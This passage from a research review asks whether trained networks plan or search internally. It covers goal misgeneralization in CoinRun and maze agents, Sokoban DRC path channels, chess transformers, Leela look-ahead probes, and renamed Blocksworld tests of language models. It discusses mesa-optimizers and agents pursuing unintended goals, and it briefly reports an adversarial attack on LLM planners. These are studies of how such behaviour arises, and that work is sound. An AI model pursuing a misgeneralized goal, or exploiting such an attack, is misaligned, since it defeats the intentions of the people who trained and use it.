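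Other experiments show that an agent can have a mixture of goals, or a goal that nobody considered. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to say whether it passed or failed, because training left open whether color or shape mattered.

In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. One agent was trained with twice as many chests as keys, then placed in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A planner that valued only chests would not have gone out of its way for extra keys. The behavior fits a learned rule to collect every key, which was a good rule in training because keys were scarce, but it also fits a planner that had come to value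 keys for themselves.

### Passing after varied training

Whether an agent follows a moved goal depends heavily on how varied the goals were in training. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to follow them anywhere in the level.

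The 2% of training levels with moved coins had this effect even though ignoring the coin would have lost the agents very little reward. If an agent that runs to the right still hits about 55% of the moved coins, it loses the reward in 45% of those levels, or 0.9% of all training levels. This small change in the training data turned a failure into a pass, but the agent didn't need to start comparing possible futures to pass. It could have learned to move toward a visible coin and jump over whatever is in the way.

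The original version of the maze game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open squares. Dead-end filling finds that route for any start and finish, so a policy that had learned this method from mazes with cheese in many places would pass every moved-cheese test without comparing routes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the maze test that avoids part of this problem. It places obstacles at random instead of generating a maze with a single route, so there can be several routes to the cheese. The best policy takes a shortest one. During training, the cheese is in a random place with probability α and in the top left corner otherwise. A test on these layouts could record whether the agent reaches the cheese and how much longer its route is than the shortest one.

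As a remedy, the paper proposes training on regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. At α = 1%, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the average reward, but it may miss the entire reward in the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Training to minimize the worst regret would concentrate on those levels. This may well give the agent the intended goal, but it leaves open how the agent finds its way there.

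In some environments, rewards also change without a researcher's intervention. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent agents to survive on a 96 × 96 grid where patches of food run out and slowly refill. The agents first explored in loops and later went directly between patches they had found, preferring those they had visited recently and those that had yielded more food. An agent could respond this flexibly to changing rewards just by storing a score for each patch and heading for the highest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that implicit planning is very hard to distinguish from a simple heuristic by behavior alone.

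### Making the test more specific to planning

Researchers can reduce the confusion over goals by first identifying the agent's goal. If the mouse goes to the top right corner, they can treat the corner as its goal and check how well it gets there from new starting points. Poor routes to the corner would then be evidence of poor navigation, but ignoring the cheese would not.

To distinguish planning from a successor representation, a test must change how places connect and let the agent discover only part of the change. A recurrent agent with a limited view could first explore the fork with the red and blue rooms and learn what lies behind each. The researcher would then swap the rooms' destinations, place the agent in each room in turn so that it discovers the swap, and return it to the fork. An agent that relied on a table of expected visits in its memory would still go left, while one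 that planned by combining single steps would go right.

Training must not include such swaps, because the agent could then learn a rule such as "after a surprise in the red room, take the other path" and pass without combining anything. The agent would also need practice at being moved from one place to another, or it might fail only because the move was unfamiliar. Even a pass would not rule out replay, since a recurrent network could update its memory on the way back to the fork. Allowing no extra time steps between the last room and the choice would make that less likely.

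## Changed rules, layouts and starting positions

Researchers can also leave the goal where it is and change something else about the problem. They then check whether the trained network still chooses well, without further training. There are four kinds of change:

- **A new layout under the old rules:** a wall appears in a Sokoban level during play.
- **An unfamiliar starting position:** a chess game begins with the pieces in a different order.
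- **A new objective:** the pieces move as usual, but a player wins in a different way.
- **New or renamed rules:** a model has to add in base 9, or solve a puzzle whose actions have meaningless names.

As with moved goals, a network that searches should cope with changed rules, layouts or starting positions, while a heuristic policy should keep making the moves that worked in training.

This inference assumes that everything the search relies on has been updated to reflect the change. A search needs a model of what each move does, a goal, and usually some way to judge unfinished positions. If any of these is out of date, the search can give wrong answers. A navigation program with an old map may compare every route and still send a driver to a closed bridge, while a driver who follows the detour signs will get across the river without comparing any routes.

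### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels in which a wall appears or disappears after play has begun. They used probes to read the network's planned box routes from its internal state at each step. They show five levels in which a new wall blocks a planned route, and the network formed a new route around it in all five. They also show five in which removing a wall opens a shorter route. The network switched to the shorter route in three of these and kept its old plan in the other two. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them.

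These examples were hand-picked, so they don't measure success rates, and ten levels are too few to show that removed walls are harder for the network than added ones. If the difference is real, plan refinement would explain it well, because an added wall creates a flaw in the current plan, while a removed wall leaves a plan that still works. A search that stops at the first workable plan and restarts only when that plan is blocked would behave the same way.

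A network that stored each square's distance to the target would have the opposite difficulty. When a shortcut opens, the smaller distances spread from square to square and the route improves quickly. When a wall closes a route, the estimates for the squares behind it still depend on each other's outdated values, so they rise by only about one per round. Researchers could look for this difference by measuring how many steps the network needs to adjust after each kind of change, using detours of equal length.

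Forming a new route around an added wall is only weak evidence of search. The network receives the whole board as input at every step, so the changed board is just another unfamiliar level, and any rule that works on unfamiliar levels may work on this one too. The only extra difficulty is that the network's memory still contains the old plan.

Bush and colleagues also tested the network with the agent removed from the board. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the plan later disappeared. They took this as evidence that the network searches for routes between boxes and targets. But no box can move without an agent to push it, so the process that produced these plans did not check whether the agent could carry them out.

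### A chess network in unfamiliar positions

The most detailed experiment of this kind is on chess. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions. They first removed all positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same color. Such positions can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece.

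The network receives a text description of the position and chooses from 1,968 possible moves in a single forward pass, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
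| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% |

The network learned how the pieces move and could apply this to new positions. In 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king. It usually avoided this mistake too, as 342 of the positions contained a pinned piece. Playing legally is not evidence of search, though, because a network can recognize legal moves without comparing where they lead.

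The puzzles come closer to testing look-ahead, since the network has to find every move of a solution. It solved 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the standard error of this 4.1-point gap is about 2.2 points, so the gap could be due to chance. However, the unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, which may have made them easier. A puzzle may also count as unfamiliar because of an extra queen that plays no part in the solution, in which case a familiar tactical pattern would still work.

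Outside the puzzles, the network agreed with Stockfish much less often in unfamiliar positions. This measure exaggerates the drop in skill when several moves are equally good. A player with 15 knights can presumably win in many ways, so a network that rarely picks Stockfish's move may still be playing well.

The Chess960 starting positions show a habit more directly. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns but keeps the same rules and objective. In 695 of the 959 nonstandard positions (72%), the network opened by moving the d2 or c2 pawn two squares forward. Stockfish did so in 28%. The network therefore adapted its first move to the arrangement much less than Stockfish did. This may not have weakened its play much, because several first moves can be nearly equal in value.

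The network's first move was among Stockfish's top ten in 88.8% of these positions, which is not much better than chance. Mészáros and colleagues point out that only about 12 first moves are realistic options. A random choice among 12 moves would be in the top ten about 83% of the time.

### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in three tournaments, one each in standard chess, Chess960 and Horde. Its opponents were five weakened versions of Stockfish, and each pair of players played 100 games. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture every white piece to win.

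| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Share of available points | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Rating on Lichess | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess players it outranks | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

The opponents in the Chess960 tournament are a useful control because they are known to search. In standard chess, the second-strongest of the weakened engines scored 64%, about the same as the network's 61%. In Chess960, that engine scored 71% and the network 36%. The five engines ranked in the same order in both tournaments, and together they gained about as much as the network lost. Poor opening moves by the network can't explain this result, because Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game.

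The network therefore depends more on knowledge specific to standard chess than these engines do, but it could still be searching. A network that looked several moves ahead would need to evaluate the positions it reached, and this one learned to evaluate positions from standard games. If its evaluations are less accurate in Chess960, it will play worse even if its look-ahead is unaffected. Determining whether chess networks look ahead at all requires studying their internals.

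On Lichess, where the network played people and other programs, its Chess960 rating was no lower than its standard one. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, which are less useful in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches as usual. Because a rating measures strength relative to opponents, it doesn't change if everyone becomes weaker by the same amount. The measured loss in strength can therefore depend on whether the opponents also rely on habit.

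This explanation is plausible, but the match between the two ratings is weak evidence for it:

- Each rating comes from only 100 games. People were the opponents in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games.
- The average opponent had a rating of 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. A player rated 1571 would expect about 6% of the points against opponents who were all rated 2041, but the network took 30%. Either the opponents varied widely in strength or the rating was too low.
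- The network drew 41% of its standard games and 14% of its Chess960 games. It sees only the current position, so it can't tell when it is about to repeat one for the third time, which makes the game a draw. If it gave away wins like this in standard chess, its standard rating understates its strength.

### A search program that can't play Horde

Mészáros and colleagues could not use ordinary Stockfish in the Horde tournament because its objective is to checkmate the opposing king, and White has no king in Horde. They used Fairy-Stockfish instead, a version with built-in support for chess variants.

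Stockfish searches but can't play Horde at all, which makes it the best counterexample to the idea that a searcher will adapt to a new objective. The network, which has no search program attached, won 76 of its 500 Horde games. If we took adaptation as the sign of search, we would conclude that the network searches and Stockfish doesn't. Fairy-Stockfish can play Horde because its programmers gave it the right rules and objective. Even its weakest version in the tournament scored 27%, compared with 15% for the network.

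A network that searched for checkmate would fail less visibly than Stockfish. It would keep producing moves, and their quality would depend on how well pursuing checkmate served the new objective. This is the same problem as goal misgeneralization.

The network's own results in Horde are hard to interpret for a similar reason. It won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, although Black is the side with the new objective. Mészáros and colleagues say that as Black it learned that capturing pieces is advantageous. But capturing undefended pieces is also a good habit in standard chess, so the network could do this without adopting a new objective. Its input also couldn't have specified one, because it describes the position and not the rules of the game.

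A fairer test would indicate to the network which objective applies. Researchers could train the network on several objectives, with an extra input that identifies each, and then test it on a new combination of them. Heuristics learned for the old objectives should also lead to bad play under the new one, as they would in a variant where a player wins by losing all their pieces.

### Blocksworld under other names

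Language models can read a description of the new rules, so researchers can tell them exactly what has changed. The standard example is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top. Suppose block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The solution is to lift A off B, put it on the table, pick up B and stack it on A.

Planning researchers describe each action by its preconditions and effects. If "pick up" is renamed "polish" throughout the description, each old plan stays correct once the names in it change too. The renaming therefore doesn't affect ordinary planning programs, but a model that relies on what usually follows "pick up" in text can no longer use those patterns.

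*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 with ordinary names and one when misleading English words replaced those names. With a solved example in the prompt, it solved 206 and 26, respectively. When the example also showed how to track the state after each action, it solved 214 and 54. The gain from 26 to 54 came from changing only the prompt, so the first score of one in 600 partly reflected how the researchers presented the task.

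*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison with models from several companies, which still solved almost none of the disguised problems.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks. They reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about as well under the new rules, while one with a procedure specific to the usual rules should do worse. In one task, the models had to add in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. In another, the knights and bishops swapped places on the chessboard, and the models had to classify a sequence of four opening moves as legal or illegal. According to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, GPT-4's accuracy was over 95% in base 10 and under 20% in base 9.

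Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the change. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, and for chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. This helps separate a failure to understand the new rule from a failure to use it. A model might pass the check but slip back into base 10 halfway through a sum.

The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. This is good evidence that the 2023 models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual rules. We can learn little about search from these results, because adding in base 9 or checking whether a move is legal doesn't require comparing alternative plans.

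### Newer models and random names

Recent models do much better on disguised problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, in eight planning domains, then replaced every name with a random string. Their paper, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, now includes results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
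|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, a search program | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's drop of 14 problems is small, and some of it may be chance, since each model had only one attempt per problem. In a package-delivery domain, Gemini solved 30 problems with ordinary names and 34 with random ones. But it wrote substantially more reasoning on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A planning program does the same work whatever the names are, so a model can differ from one even when its scores on the two versions are nearly equal.

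Gemini's success doesn't show that it searches either. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method solves any Blocksworld problem in at most four actions per block, without comparing plans, and it works whatever the actions are called. Success under new names therefore shows that a procedure doesn't depend on the names, which is true of many procedures besides search.

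Other tests still show large losses in accuracy. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. It solved 67.5% with none replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The shortest solutions stayed the same length, so greater depth can't explain the drop. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models planning directly solved none of its renamed Blocksworld problems. These results depend heavily on the model, so one model's failure is weak evidence about language models in general.

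### Unfamiliar wording

A model that could plan with familiar names may still fail on a renamed problem because it has trouble working with the new ones. Debnath and colleagues found that the extra failures all came from badly formed actions and actions that were impossible at that point. An answer also counted as wrong if it used a name from outside the renamed problem, so a model that found a correct plan but wrote one of the old names would fail.

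Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, used reinforcement learning to train one language model to invent names that made another model's plans fail. These names reduced planning success by more than 70%, although the problems remained solvable. The models still showed some understanding of the renamed problems, but they reasoned less well and were worse at correcting themselves.

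*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports that renaming severely reduced the models' performance when they had to plan directly, but not when they only had to translate the problem into a formal language for a planning program. The models could therefore extract the rules from the renamed problem. They seem to have had trouble keeping track of the unfamiliar names while planning.

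A low score under a fixed token limit is weak evidence of a heuristic policy, because the model may have needed more reasoning than the limit allowed. *EvoPlan* reports that misleading names made Qwen3-32B's reasoning longer, and that the system using this model needed a larger reasoning budget to do well on problems with such names.

### Contamination and broad training

Unfamiliar wording can hide a general procedure that a model has learned. Contamination, where the test problems or very similar ones were in the training data, can make a model appear to have such a procedure when it doesn't. Disguised Blocksworld has been public for years, so a newer model may have trained on the disguised version. Corrêa and colleagues reduced this risk by generating new problems and using random strings. Even so, Gemini consistently recognized four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban,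 from their structure alone and could then apply methods it had learned for them.

Recognizing the domain doesn't seem to explain Gemini's results, though. After the renaming, Gemini solved 7 fewer problems in the four domains it recognized (97 instead of 104) and 7 fewer in the four it never recognized (134 instead of 141). If it had relied on identifying the domain, we would expect a larger loss in the four it never recognized.

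Broad training can have a similar effect even if no test problem occurs in the training data. A network that trains under many different rules may learn a policy that takes the rule as one more input. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes an encoder (a network that turns text into a list of numbers) used to pick the right action from a set of candidates. The encoder trained on pairs of situations that differed in one condition, such as whether an amount had crossed a threshold, and therefore in the correct action. After this training, it chose correctly in both situations for 98.7% of pairs under new rules, compared with 30% before.

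This is a large gain, but nothing suggests that the encoder began to search. The paper doesn't call it rule-following either, because the encoder might be ignoring the stated rule and using a learned pattern in the situations. The paper proposes a control, which had not yet been run, that keeps the facts and candidate actions the same and changes only the rule, so that a different action becomes correct. Researchers would then repeat the test with the rule deleted or shuffled. If accuracy stayed the same without the rule, the encoder could not have been using it.

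### Running known programs through the same changes

The most direct way to find out what a change measures is to apply it to programs whose methods we know. These should include at least one that searches and one that follows fixed heuristics, and all of them should perform about as well as the network before the change. If the change affects both kinds of program equally, it can't separate search from heuristics.

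The chess tournaments included search programs of about the right strength as controls, but no known heuristic policy. A policy based on general rules, such as capturing undefended pieces and protecting the king, might lose very little strength in Chess960 because its rules don't depend on the starting position. If so, a network that kept its strength in Chess960 would not have been shown to search.

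In Blocksworld, the recipe of putting every block on the table can serve as the known heuristic policy. Renaming the actions can't distinguish it from a search program, because both work equally well after the change. A better test would be to allow only three stacks. The recipe then fails with five blocks, because it needs five places on the table. A search program could still reach every arrangement, and could easily check them all, since five blocks can be arranged in three marked places in only 2,520 ways.

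| Change to a five-block puzzle | Search with the old rules built in | Search that reads the rules | Table recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrangement of blocks | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| New names, translated for each program | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Room for only three stacks | may make illegal moves | succeeds | fails |

Researchers should first ask a language model simple questions about the new limit, such as whether a given move is legal. They should also run the test without stating the limit, to check that the model uses it. If the model answered the questions correctly but still tried to put all five blocks on the table, that would be good evidence that it was following the recipe. Success would rule out this recipe but not all others, since a fixed procedure could also rearrange blocks using three stacks.

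## What the insides of the tested networks show

Guez and colleagues concluded from the DRC's behavior that it plans. Researchers have since found that DRC networks contain plans and use them to choose moves, but they disagree about whether a DRC finds these plans by search. Researchers have also found look-ahead inside a chess network that plays without a search program, at least in some kinds of position.

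These studies rely mainly on probes, which read facts from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The network may not use a fact that a probe can read, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the behavior changes as predicted.

### Future box moves in the DRC

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square of a Sokoban board, the direction in which a box would next leave that square, if one ever did. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

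A probe could also succeed by computing the moves itself. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse. Each of their successful probes also had only 160 parameters and read the activations at a single square, so it had little capacity to solve a puzzle itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the activations so that the probe would read a different direction for a box, and the box went in that direction in 49.3% of cases. They noticed that the network seemed to resist moves that would obviously trap the box, so they also tried all three alternative directions in each position and counted a success if any of them worked. This raised the success rate to 82.5%. But if each attempt independently had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one of the three would work 87% of the time, so the higher rate is not evidence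 that this resistance explains the failures.

Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. In 200 levels the agent had to choose a route for itself, and in another 200 it had to choose one for a box. They added the directions learned by their probes to the activations in the third layer. The agent then walked the long way in 98.8% of the first set and pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of the second. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

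The interventions are good evidence that the DRC acts on an internal plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also found such a plan in a feed-forward network trained on Sokoban. The thinking-time test could not have detected that plan because it works only on networks with memory.

### How the DRC builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the same trained network as the 2024 study, but explains how it makes its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one value for every square of the board. After inspecting all of them by hand, Taufeeque and colleagues labeled 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will get pushed right. Some channels store moves more than about ten steps away, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different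 times.

The network builds a route in four steps, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting:** Weights that respond to boxes and targets raise the path values on a few squares next to them. This creates short segments that lead away from boxes and toward targets.
2. **Growing:** Other weights extend each segment square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a segment tends to turn only when it can't continue.
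3. **Pruning:** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a segment also carry these negative values back along it, which erases part of the segment and lets another route emerge.
4. **Competing:** When two directions are active on the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

On one 20 × 20 level, a segment growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, turned a corner further along and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back toward the junction and weakened the straight route, so the other branch replaced it and eventually met the segment growing from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the segment did not retreat, and the finished plan went through the wall.

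This pruning resembles the dead-end filling of the maze networks, but the DRC can also choose between two routes that both work. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first, then one suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, showed the same kinds of growth and competition.

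To test their labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels instead. Path channels outnumber the others, which could explain part of the difference, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Path channels therefore store most of what the network needs to remember, though the other channels also contribute. The researchers could not find a meaning for 21 of the 37 non-path channels.

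The mechanism also explains some of the behavioral results. Segments take time to grow, so thinking steps help, and longer corridors need more steps. Many segments grow at once, which is consistent with the lack of correlation with A*.

### Three verdicts on one kind of network

Bush and colleagues say that the DRC's algorithm strongly resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". Their definition of planning requires an agent to evaluate its plans. As evidence that the DRC does this, they give examples in which it first plans a route that won't work and then replaces it. They describe this evidence as qualitative, and plan refinement would produce the same examples.

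Taufeeque and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the DRC searches, because their stricter definition requires a choice between competing plans. They saw the network replace one plan with another but did not find two plans present at the same time. They also trained a probe to find a value for each plan, but it did not succeed.

In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the same network. They present the DRC as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Some of them repeated this in a 2026 talk at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In the slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but say more cautiously that it has "sort of a value function".

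| Verdict | What the definition requires | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues: it plans, apparently by search | Forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them | Plans that change when a route is blocked, and interventions that change the moves |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024: probably no search | Several plans, with selection by predicted value | No value found for each plan, and no correlation with A* |
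| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026: a mesa-optimizer | Many plans, with selection by some evaluation criterion | Route segments that compete until the stronger wins |

Between 2024 and 2026, the researchers found competing routes and became willing to count the strength of a path's activation as its value. The definitions from the two years are nearly the same, so they don't explain the change of verdict.

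This strength can reasonably be treated as a value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, both effects spread along the route, and the network generally takes the stronger route. But it doesn't measure the reward the network trained on. Each move reduces that reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, yet the activations don't reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter route because its segments connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network also has a slight bias, choosing "down" when "down" and "right" tie.

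The DRC seems to search, in a parallel and rather crude way. It holds competing partial routes and selects among them, which is more than repairing a single plan. It chooses whichever route connects first, as some search algorithms do. Breadth-first search, for example, explores all routes at the same speed and stops when one reaches the goal, so it finds a shortest route without scoring any.

It is less clear whether the DRC is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to represent an objective internally. The DRC represents the targets, but its preference for short routes exists only in how quickly segments grow. The network also chooses between directions on individual squares, and researchers have not found a total score for each route. A definition that requires an explicit score would exclude the DRC.

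### Strong chess without a search program

The chess network from Ruoss and colleagues plays without an external search program and scores one legal move at a time. Any look-ahead inside it would therefore have to happen while it scores a single move.

The network's results are compatible with both look-ahead and learned rules for judging positions. It scored 95.4% on the puzzles, compared with 95.6% for the chess program AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data, which searched for 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2711.

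Ruoss and colleagues recognized that a transformer might carry out a search across its layers, with deeper networks searching further. They trained small networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters:

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Deeper networks generally did better, up to 16 layers. A search that went one step further with each layer might produce this improvement, but so might a set of heuristics, as with thinking steps in the DRC. Performance did not improve from 16 to 32 layers, but this is not good evidence against search, since the networks may not have learned to use the extra layers.

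In overwhelmingly winning positions, the network also sometimes switched between different ways of winning and made no progress. This may not show a failure to plan, because the training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so a network that found both mates would not have favored the faster one. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five seemed to be winning. The network's rating therefore includes some help from a search program, but only in positions that were already won.

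### Later moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It has 15 layers, chooses a move in a single forward pass, and reaches a Lichess rating of over 2600. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes them easy to relate to the board.

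The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the about 22,500 (2.5%) that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. Simple heuristics were less likely to be enough for these. In each puzzle, Leela makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second.

In the first experiment, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected which move was best. They ran the network on both boards, then copied one square's activations from the changed board's run into the original board's run. If this made the correct move less likely, the square's original activations contained information that the network needed.

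The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Copying its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. Those 61 exclude the changed square and the square where the first move lands, which were bound to matter.

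Next, they looked for the part of the network that uses this information. Attention heads copy information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often copies it from the third move's square to the first move's square. Blocking this single connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together.

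Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

The three experiments are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead on many of these puzzles, but they don't show how often it does so in other positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, usually because Leela has sacrificed a piece there. This was true of only 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues avoided the word "search" because they followed only one line of play in each puzzle and so could not tell whether Leela compares different lines.

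### Two lines of play

In a follow-up that examined longer lines and alternatives, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's activations contain some information about the fifth and even the seventh move. A probe predicted the seventh move poorly, though still better than a probe on a random network, so the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

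A later move mattered most when the opponent had just captured a piece on the square of Leela's previous move, and least when Leela's move would capture the piece that the opponent had just moved. The important attention heads also differed between lines that ended in checkmate and lines that did not. This suggests several specialized mechanisms, which we would not expect of a search program that treats all moves alike.

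To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about 50%. Disturbing the activations on the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. Later moves in both lines therefore influence the decision.

This is the closest these studies come to finding search in Leela, but the network may work out each line separately and compare them only at its output. The output turns the scores of all moves into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score makes the others more likely. Under a generous definition, working out the lines separately would still be search, since the network would evaluate two partial plans and favor the better one. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

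### Correct moves that the final layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, extended a method that shows which move Leela would play if it stopped after any given layer. Using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer would have played the correct move but the full network did not, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

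The network still seemed to look ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles, and the square of the third move was again unusually important. But the solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its late layers favor safe moves, which are sensible in most games.

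They tested this by changing the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It's weaker evidence that look-ahead had found all the correct moves, because the same change also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward aggressive play, so making the network more aggressive will help whether or not look-ahead has found the solution. In a more direct test, Sandmann and colleagues took forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer still preferred the correct move, and blocked the connection in layer 12 that carries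 information about the third move. The correct move lost first place in only 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, look-ahead elsewhere in the network or heuristics must have supported the move.

Leela sometimes represents the correct continuation but plays a different move. A network that misses a two-move checkmate may therefore still have looked ahead, so a failed puzzle is weaker evidence against look-ahead than it seems.

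Playing strength is not a reliable measure of look-ahead either. In a tournament between versions of Leela that stopped at different layers, the last layer raised the rating the most, from 1670 to 2268. But that layer also discarded many correct solutions. In most of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first partway through the layer and lost first place in the layer's final calculation.

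In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, their network had a rating of 2299 and a Leela network without tree search had a rating of 2292. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network may also look ahead internally, since it is similar to Leela's in architecture and strength. This is plausible, but equal strength can't establish it, because a network that looks further ahead could have the same rating as one that judges positions better.

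### What internal evidence can miss

A demonstration of look-ahead applies only to the positions researchers tested. Leela may look ahead when there is a sacrifice to calculate but rely on heuristics in a quiet position. Because the experiments used selected puzzles, they don't show how often Leela's moves in an ordinary game depend on look-ahead.

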